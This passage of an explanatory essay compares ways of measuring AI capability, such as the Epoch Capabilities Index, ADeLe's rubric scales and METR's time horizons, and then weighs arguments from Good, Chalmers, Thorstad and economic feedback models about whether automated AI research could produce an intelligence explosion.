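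The ADeLe Team start from the tasks instead. Their method, the one mentioned at the start for forecasting success on individual problems, uses 18 capabilities, including attention, comprehension, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. For each capability, experts helped write a rubric that defines levels of demand. The method then works in three steps:

1. Rate every problem in a set of benchmarks on all 18 scales.
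2. Run a model on the problems and plot, for each capability, how its success rate changes as the demand increases. The point at which success becomes unlikely indicates the model's level.
3. Rate a new problem on the same scales, and predict the result by comparing its demands with the model's levels.

Suppose a model can usually solve problems that require chemistry up to level 3 and arithmetic up to level 5. It will probably fail a problem that requires level 4 chemistry and level 2 arithmetic, and its profile shows that chemistry is the reason. Such a prediction is harder to make from Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, because a 7 out of 10 for reasoning doesn't show which problems a model can solve.

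Fixed rubrics also avoid a weakness of the ECI, which is that a model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds other models and benchmarks, even if nobody has retested it. A level on an ADeLe scale refers to the rubric rather than to other models. Someone still has to choose the 18 capabilities, but the team found that this choice matters less than one might expect, as long as researchers check which dimensions predict results.

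The ratings also suggest that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. The team compared the capabilities that 14 benchmarks were designed to test with those their problems demanded. Agreement was 40% for the best benchmark and 0% for nine others. A low score on a reasoning benchmark might be due to missing knowledge, so it is risky to build a profile of a model's capabilities from benchmark names alone.

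### Which measure predicts better

To test the single number, Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, and used the others as a check. Their formula,

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median accounted for 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than simply guessing the average horizon, although it consists of software tasks like many of METR's.

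A combined score is usually a better predictor than a single test, even a test on a closely related subject. FrontierMath appeared to predict horizons even better, at 97%, but with only about ten models, a figure that high could easily arise by chance. The 85% is also partly due to the range of models included. Capabilities and horizons both rose steeply between old and new models, so any measure that tracked release dates would predict horizons fairly well.

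The ADeLe Team attempted a harder kind of prediction, which was whether each of 15 models would solve individual problems, including problems from tasks left out when fitting the predictions. They used the same measure of accuracy as Hardy and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5. On unseen tasks, accuracy averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.73 for a small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o. The average was 0.82 on new problems from familiar tasks, so predictions were only slightly worse on unseen tasks.

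Hardy and colleagues reached 0.90 with a single general factor, but this doesn't show that one factor predicts better than ADeLe's 18 scales. They predicted missing answers within benchmarks they had already analysed, where other models' answers show how hard each question is, whereas ADeLe has to estimate difficulty from the problem itself. The ADeLe Team say that a single dimension predicts much less well than their full set. But all 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the 18 scales may miss some strengths and weaknesses of agents that work for hours.

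### Adding dimensions and people to the ECI

A four-axis version of the ECI, from August 2026, scores each model on four abilities instead of one. It also includes nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts. A single axis can't fit both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

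In the new version, the expected score of model or person $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

where $g_b$ is the score from guessing, $\theta_{mk}$ is the level of ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, unlike in Kovacs and Conway's theory. A version that required all the abilities at once failed to produce a stable solution.

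The resulting axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. On the scientific axis, the leading models were probably above every human level, including committees of experts. On puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts. On long practical tasks, they had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist. On the question-answering axis, humans appeared to lead only because nobody had run the newest models on the tests that define it. These estimates predate GPT-6 Astra.

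The four axes predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than one axis did, by about 1,000 units of log probability, with an uncertainty of 33. But this comparison includes human scores and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis was bound to get wrong. In Zhu's test, which used only AI models, three factors predicted 81% of the variation, only slightly more than the 77% predicted by a simple average. Extra dimensions may therefore matter much more for comparing AI models with people than for ranking the models.

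The axes also depend partly on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs on those scores alone produced different axes. The runs agreed only with two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs put the leading models below the average person on puzzles. The data support more than one dimension, but they don't establish that intelligence has four natural components.

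### When one number is enough

A single score is enough to tell whether a new generation of models is broadly ahead of the last, or to make a rough forecast for tasks like those already in the index, but it is a poor guide for choosing between rival models. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 implies a horizon about 30% longer. But Astra trails by three points in software engineering, which is a more useful comparison for a software company. The company should also test both models in its own harness. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field.

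An employer needs to know which model is best and whether it is good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A profile would be more useful here if it covered the skills the work depends on, because one inadequate skill can make the whole result unusable.

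Those skills may be getting harder to list. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines here as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model designed games for a small keyboard that has no public instructions, and it screened 22 business ideas before developing one. Mollick still finds it well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but he says the gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and are now harder to describe. Evaluators can't rate a model on a skill they haven't identified, so they may have to find the next set of scales by studying where good models fail at real work.

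## Whether the size of a capability gain can be measured

GPT-5 beats GPT-4 under almost any weighting of tasks, but a ranking can't show whether AI is improving faster than it used to. Suppose a company releases model P in 2023, a better model Q in 2024 and a still better model R in 2025. Its progress has sped up only if R improves on Q by more than Q improved on P. To compare those improvements, we need a scale on which equal differences in score mean equal gains in capability.

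The claim that AI capability is accelerating needs at least an interval scale, and "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. Temperature shows the difference. Ranking a pond, a bath and a kettle from coolest to hottest uses an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Celsius is an interval scale because every degree is the same size, so we can say that a pan of water is heating up faster than before. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, so 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K.

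Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that we have no good scale for either general capability or particular capabilities. A test score is linked to the skill being tested, and that skill is linked to capability in the wider sense, which is what people care about. Loose links are good enough for a ranking. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. To measure the size of a difference, both links must be almost exact. This is true in sprinting, where a time over 100 metres is very nearly what we mean by speed, but not in football, where running speed is only one part of being a good player and is loosely related to the whole.

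Chess ratings show the size of a gain better than most measures do, because a chess player's ability is nearly the same thing as her chance of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, whoever the two players are. But on a coding test, a small, consistent advantage could let one model outscore another 999 times in 1,000 without making it a thousand times better at coding.

### Where the ECI gets its units

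Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The size of a point depends on the assumption that benchmark scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Going from 50% to 73% counts the same as going from 88% to 95%.

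Other curves fit about as well. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and each version accounted for roughly 86% or 87% of the variation in scores. On the straight line, a step from 50% to 73% is more than three times as large as one from 88% to 95%.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters little for the overall picture, and worries more about the benchmarks. Researchers design new tests to separate current models. If a new test is very sensitive to differences among the latest models, a small improvement will produce a large jump in scores. The index can correct for this by giving the test a steeper slope, but only if every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores still rank the models but no longer determine how far apart they are.

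People's impressions don't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump seem less impressive, or that there were too few scores for old models. Lewis's explanation is that the index wasn't guaranteed to match people's sense of how big a gain is.

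### Two pictures of the same progress

METR's time horizon seems to avoid these problems, because minutes have a true zero and equal steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. One of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), put the growth over the next nine months at about sixfold, or a doubling every three and a half months. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI, the ECI of the leading models has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress looks explosive on a graph of time horizons but steady on a graph of ECI scores.

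They can nevertheless describe the same models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, has one of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. If GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, the step between the two Claude models compares with earlier progress as follows:

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Later gain as a share of the earlier one |
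|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of time horizon | 289 | 426 | 147% |
| Doublings of time horizon | 6.2 | 1.3 | 21% |
| ECI points | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |

A single upgrade added more than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5, if progress is measured in minutes. If it is measured in doublings or ECI points, the same upgrade added about a fifth of what developers had gained since GPT-4.

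This oddity isn't peculiar to Opus 4.6. If a horizon $h$ doubles every $T$ months, then

$$h(t) - h(t-T) = h(t-T)$$

so the latest doubling always adds as much as everything before it. Anyone who treats minutes as units of capability must accept that the past few months have outweighed the whole previous history of the field, and that this was just as true in 2021.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from the way people work rather than from AI. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and a model climbs one step every seven months, the difficulty it can handle rises at a constant rate while its horizon in minutes grows exponentially. Research on how long people take to answer test questions fits this, since differences in ability tend to multiply completion times rather than add to them. In METR's data, solving another 6% of the tasks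 corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the gain with Opus 4.6 amounts to solving only about another 8% of the tasks.

The close agreement between doublings and ECI points in the table doesn't prove that either is the right scale, because both methods pass scores through a logistic curve and rely heavily on programming tests. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the ECI is more likely to be linear because it draws on more data and more varied data. The additional data should make a model's score less noisy, but it doesn't establish how much capability a point represents.

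### How firm the time horizons are

In January 2026 METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In March it corrected its calculation, which had mistakenly penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It changed the horizons of earlier models less, and tended to raise those of the weakest models.

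The same analysis also estimated Opus 4.6's horizon using other reasonable methods. Fitting different curves changed the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it from about 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and dropped below 50% at a shorter task length. Because the horizon can fall when performance improves, it is a poor guide to the size of a single step.

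Long tasks are also scarce. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show whether the best models are still on the exponential trend.

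None of this changes the long-run trend much. A twofold error is large for a single model, but small compared with the rise from about two seconds for GPT-2 to many hours for recent models. The uncertainty matters more for claims about recent acceleration, which depend on a few models at the end of the curve.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the ECI scores of 17 models released between late 2021 and the end of 2025, each the best of its time. The slope rises from about 8 points a year to about 15, with the bend in April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the bend could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

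Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's horizon counted in doublings, and an index of mathematics tests. Each of these trends was best described by one line for ordinary models and a line two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

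Lewis offers a different explanation for the bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes in the ECI are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. Longer tasks can separate models more sharply. On a task that requires 20 correct steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 12% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable succeeds 36%. Both trends may therefore have bent because researchers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, in which case one bend doesn't confirm the other.

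Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration, correctly measured by the index, could also produce steeper slopes. The WeirdML results are compatible with both explanations. Lewis argues that WeirdML should show no artificial bend because it is a single test rather than several joined together. Epoch AI points out that it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change.

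Reasoning models have advanced faster than their predecessors on tests of mathematics and programming. Companies targeted both subjects, and computers can check the answers. To show that a general capacity was improving faster, researchers would need to find the same acceleration in subjects that nobody targeted, on tests that stayed the same throughout.

### What can still be measured

Lewis's argument doesn't affect rankings, because no change of scale that preserves order can put GPT-4 above GPT-5. Some comparisons of size also hold on every such scale. For example, the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the first gap contains the second. Which gap is larger can depend on the scale only when neither gap contains the other, as with GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5.

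A proper unit of capability may also be developed later. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists reached a sound scale by improving their instruments and their theory together. Lewis thinks AI is a harder case because its measures differ in overall shape rather than by small distortions, and because it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

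We can measure outcomes that have their own units, such as dollars, without such a theory. Suppose a model costs $2 for each attempt at an insurance claim and succeeds a quarter of the time, and a person spends $6 worth of time checking each attempt. If the firm repeats failed attempts until one works, a finished claim costs an average of $8 divided by 0.25, or $32. If a new model costs $3 per attempt and succeeds three quarters of the time, and checking still costs $6, the average falls to $12. The firm can compare this saving of $20 a claim directly with the saving from the next model.

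Research speed can also be measured in natural units. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, and METR has examined how much of the improvement came from people and how much from AI agents. But some claims about research speed depend on an index. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and the benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

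Natural units also have limits. Prices, working habits and the rest of the business affect a firm's costs as much as the model does, and economic results often arrive too late to serve as a warning. Natural units don't make extrapolation safe either. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

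The lack of a unit is not evidence against a general capacity, since temperature was a single real quantity long before anyone could measure it properly. But without a unit, defenders of the single-capacity view can't yet say how fast the capacity is growing. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this difficulty for arguments about rapid self-improvement. Stated goals are therefore better to track, even if one capacity lies behind every gain. Nobody can check a forecast that intelligence will double, whereas the insurer can check whether a forecast of $12 a claim came true.

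## What the argument for rapid self-improvement needs

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Some people expect this to become an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the best-known argument for it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument runs roughly as follows:

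1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

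Step 3 follows from Good's definition of ultraintelligence, which excludes a machine that outdid everyone at law, medicine and poetry but couldn't design machines. Step 4, which Good leaves unstated, requires the better machines to be better at designing machines in particular, and by enough to keep the process going. Good assumes here that the ability to design machines rises with general ability.

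He also compares the machine with any one person, but the companies that build today's models employ thousands of researchers. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might still be less capable than the team that built it, though running many copies could make up for that.

### Chalmers's argument with and without intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's passage and restates it as an argument with explicit premises, so that readers can see which one they would have to deny. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will lead to AI+ because developers will probably reach human level by a method they can extend. They could improve a learning algorithm, for example, or run it for longer,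 whereas human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to go beyond it.

The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain stays below about 22%.

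Percentages like these only make sense if intelligence can be measured on a scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, and he restricts it to scales that fit our intuitions. This restriction is loose, because people disagree about whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the bigger advance.

His second version does without intelligence altogether. It uses two capacities, $G$ and $H$. Let $G(x)$ be system $x$'s level of $G$, and $G'(x)$ the highest level of $G$ in any system that $x$ could create. $G$ is self-amplifying if we can create systems with more of it than we have, and if any two systems $a$ and $b$ in the line that follows, with $G(a) > G(b)$, satisfy

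$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose our level of $G$ is 1 and the best system we can create has a level of 1.2. Under this premise, that system can create one at least 1.2 times as good as our best, which means a level of at least 1.44. Repeating this step takes the level above 100 after 26 generations. $G$ could be skill at AI research alone, so the premise need only be about that one skill.

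Most people care about an explosion in AI research skill because of other capacities that might come with it, such as the ability to cure diseases or make weapons, which are examples of $H$. Chalmers's other premise is that for any level of $H$, some level of $G$ is high enough to guarantee it. This is a claim about transfer, in the broad sense that progress in one domain brings progress in another. The training experiments give it mixed support, since models trained on mathematics also improved in science and programming but hardly at all in medicine.

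The premise also doesn't specify how fast $H$ grows. If $H$ goes up by one point each time $G$ doubles, the 26 generations that multiply $G$ by more than 100 add fewer than seven points to $H$. Chalmers writes that $H$ will explode along with $G$, but his premises establish only that $H$ will eventually exceed any given level.

He adds that $G$ and $H$ need not go together in one system, as long as systems with more $G$ are better at creating systems with $H$. An AI researcher that knew no medicine might still train an excellent medical model if it could get the medical data.

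### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers supports proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

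Defining $G$ as design capacity avoids the confusion, but then the example no longer supports the premise. Turing was much better than the average person at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything.

For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. His main objections concern growth, so most of them apply equally to a loop that improves only AI research:

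- **Ideas get harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies spent far more on the research.
- **Bottlenecks.** If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.
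- **Resource limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Weak returns to hardware.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

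Thorstad also argues that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually levels off. A 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

The argument from hardware depends on the choice of units, as Chalmers's percentages do. Equal gains in chess rating multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. The same results can therefore suggest weak or strong returns to computing power, depending on whether they are measured in ratings or odds. They also concern hardware, while a system that improves AI may do so mainly through software.

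The fishing argument is stronger, but rising difficulty doesn't by itself slow progress. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, points out that AI systems' research output could grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Progress then speeds up even though each doubling is harder than the last. Chip companies, in contrast, had to hire and pay more engineers, because better chips did not supply them.

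Another exchange under the same post is about how long the growth must last. One commenter thinks a few days would be enough, because people would lose control of events once machines surpassed them. The reply is that a short burst would resemble the population growth of the past two centuries, which was impressive but not a break in history. They disagree more about what counts as a singularity than about how AI will develop. A burst that ended at ten times today's research speed would prove the most dramatic forecasts wrong but still leave governments very little time to respond.

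### Is there a general power to improve things?

Robin Hanson parodied the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias by imagining a theory of "betterness". Its discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, then to improve the theory itself, and soon everything is better. The story sounds silly because "better" covers countless unrelated things, and people improve them one at a time. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similarly broad word for being good at mental tasks. If so, a machine has no single property it could increase to make itself more intelligent.

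One reply is that mental tasks have more in common than health and tidiness do. A better way of training language models can improve their translation, arithmetic and programming at once. Hanson's parody is also about a general power of improvement, so it leaves open whether a system good only at AI research could improve AI research.

Chollet made a different objection in the essay that Yudkowsky answered in 2017. He argued that self-improving systems already exist and have not improved explosively. One example is science, which produces instruments, computers and better-educated scientists, which all help produce more science. But discoveries get harder and large groups are difficult to coordinate, so a rapidly growing effort has produced roughly steady progress. He also thought that most of a person's ability comes from the surrounding civilisation, so improving a brain on its own would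 achieve little.

Yudkowsky's reply draws on the fact that science has never been able to improve the scientist's brain. The number of scientists has also grown slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They estimate that once AI does all the research on AI, even today's pace of efficiency gains would increase the automated workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The history of science is therefore good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but weaker evidence about automated AI research, where results immediately supply more researchers.

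Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to answer. An AI doing research can read everything people have written, but it still needs chips, electricity and experiments, and better software doesn't directly provide more of them.

### A feedback loop in research

Economists have a simple model of such a loop that never mentions intelligence:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ is software efficiency. If it doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute.
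- $\dot A / A$ is the growth rate of $A$, its increase per year as a fraction of its current level.
- $R$ is research effort, by people or AI systems.
- $\lambda$ is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, twice the effort raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.4, each doubling of $A$ lowers the growth rate by 24% unless effort increases.
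- $c$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

When a fixed number of people do the research, $R$ stays the same and growth slows as $A$ rises, as Thorstad expects. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, more efficient software lets the developer run more AI systems, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

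If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer. Under this equation, efficiency grows explosively when the ratio is above 1 and at a slowing rate when it is below 1.

Researchers can estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from past progress. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, $R^\lambda$ must have risen as fast as $A^\beta$, so the ratio equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort grows 2.5-fold, the ratio is log 3 divided by log 2.5, or about 1.2.

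The answer depends heavily on the estimates used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of efficiency growth, including threefold a year for pretraining and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort grew about as fast as the supply of AI chips, roughly 3.3-fold a year, the first estimate gives a ratio of 0.92 and the second gives 1.93.

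Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of the ratio for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan's group calculates that if the ratio stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Several members of the group work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, but the group acknowledges that these figures rest on limited data and simplified assumptions.

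All this describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises the productivity of AI research today. In their model, acceleration can sustain itself only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, about 60% of that threshold, though they see evidence that the effect is getting stronger.

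This calculation can use the ECI even though nobody knows whether its points are equal. It multiplies the productivity gain per point by the number of points that a given rise in efficiency yields, so the size of a point cancels out if both figures describe the same models. Efficiency has a natural unit, the compute saved. The claim that AI research will accelerate is therefore easier to test than the claim that intelligence will.

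### Experiments and waiting time

The model treats research effort as one quantity, but research needs both labour and computers for running experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily extra labour can replace this compute. A restaurant with one oven gains little from a hundredth cook, and if AI research is like that, there is a limit to effective research effort however many AI researchers a company runs. An explosion would then happen only if ideas got easier to find so fast that even a constant human staff could set one off, which the paper considers fairly implausible. If labour can readily replace compute, for example through better planning of experiments, an explosion looks possible.

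According to Chan and colleagues, an intelligence explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already use very small models to predict some results for larger ones, and better prediction methods might reduce the need for large experiments.

Time is another limit. When the ratio is above 1, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after a finite time. With the values 0.6 and 0.4, all the doublings together take less than eight times as long as the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is possible only if the generation time, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If every generation needs a three-month training run, only eight fit into two years, however large each improvement is.

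Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. A fixed generation time therefore rules out the most extreme version of the argument but would still allow very fast progress. Developers may also improve an existing model instead of training a new one, which shortens the loop.

### The last fifth of the work

The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI can do all the research. Suppose AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

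$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 days takes 28, with 8 days for the part AI does and 20 for the part it can't do. That is about 3.6 times the old speed. However fast AI gets at its part, the rest still takes 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed five times.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up |
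|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 80% | Unlimited | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 10 times |

Halving the human share of the work, from 20% to 10%, does more than making AI ten times faster at what it already does. Reassigning people doesn't remove the fivefold limit, because even if all the researchers moved to the fifth that still needs humans and divided it up perfectly, they would get through only five times as much of it. This assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers would probably look for projects that need less human work.

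Bottlenecks also exist within the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI makes one of them use 100 times less, the total falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Some components also have a fixed limit on improvement. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI may produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the components AI doesn't improve.

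For the acceleration to last, the share of research tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates: the growth rate of effective compute, and the rate at which the bottleneck from those tasks eases as their share shrinks.

If AI's own part of the research takes almost no time, research speed is 1 divided by the human share, so halving the share doubles the speed. With a ratio $\lambda/\beta$ of 1.5, growth accelerates only if the human share falls by more than 37% each time software efficiency doubles. Starting from 20%, the share would have to fall below 13% after one doubling, below 8% after two and below 5% after three.

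That expectation is reasonable on the single-capacity view. The remaining work might be choosing which experiments to run and noticing when a result looks wrong. If these tasks draw on the same capacity as the coding and debugging that AI already does, AI should soon be able to do them too as that capacity grows, even if nobody trains models on them.

The task-and-goal view predicts that the remaining fifth of the work will persist, because companies first automated the parts with plentiful examples and quick, clear scores, leaving work that is harder to train models on. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so a model can't practise such judgements millions of times. This version of the argument resembles Vinding's picture of growth as a network with many bottlenecks.

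However, defenders of the task-and-goal view can't be sure that the remaining human work will last long. They expect each task to need its own data and training, but an AI company has a strong incentive to provide both and would have a large automated staff to help. Separate efforts could therefore shrink the human share of research quickly without any general capacity, so the laboratories' figures on how much research they have automated are not enough to decide between the views. Progress on research tasks that no one had targeted would favour the single-capacity view.

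### From AI research to other fields

A self-improvement loop in AI research is possible even if general intelligence doesn't exist. It needs systems that are good at improving AI software, a ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ above 1, and enough compute and automation to avoid the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which contribute to better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which contribute to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating efficiency.

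Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency. Suppose a fourfold rise in efficiency at first doubles a broad capability, measured by its economic value. If the same rise later adds only 15%, AI research could be speeding up while its effect on the rest of the economy fades. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if scaling is enough for models to surpass people at improving algorithms, but a shortage of data limits them at other tasks. They find it plausible partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

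Gains in AI research ability could spread to other abilities in at least three ways. The most direct is through a single general capacity, because systems that got better at AI research would also get better at everything else. The training experiments found only weak transfer between distant subjects, which is evidence against relying on this, though they used fairly small models.

Chalmers suggests that AI researchers could build separate systems for other fields, an approach that doesn't require such a capacity. An automated laboratory might produce a model for tax law one week and another for crop diseases the next. It would have to get data and feedback for each field, but it could do the design work much faster than people.

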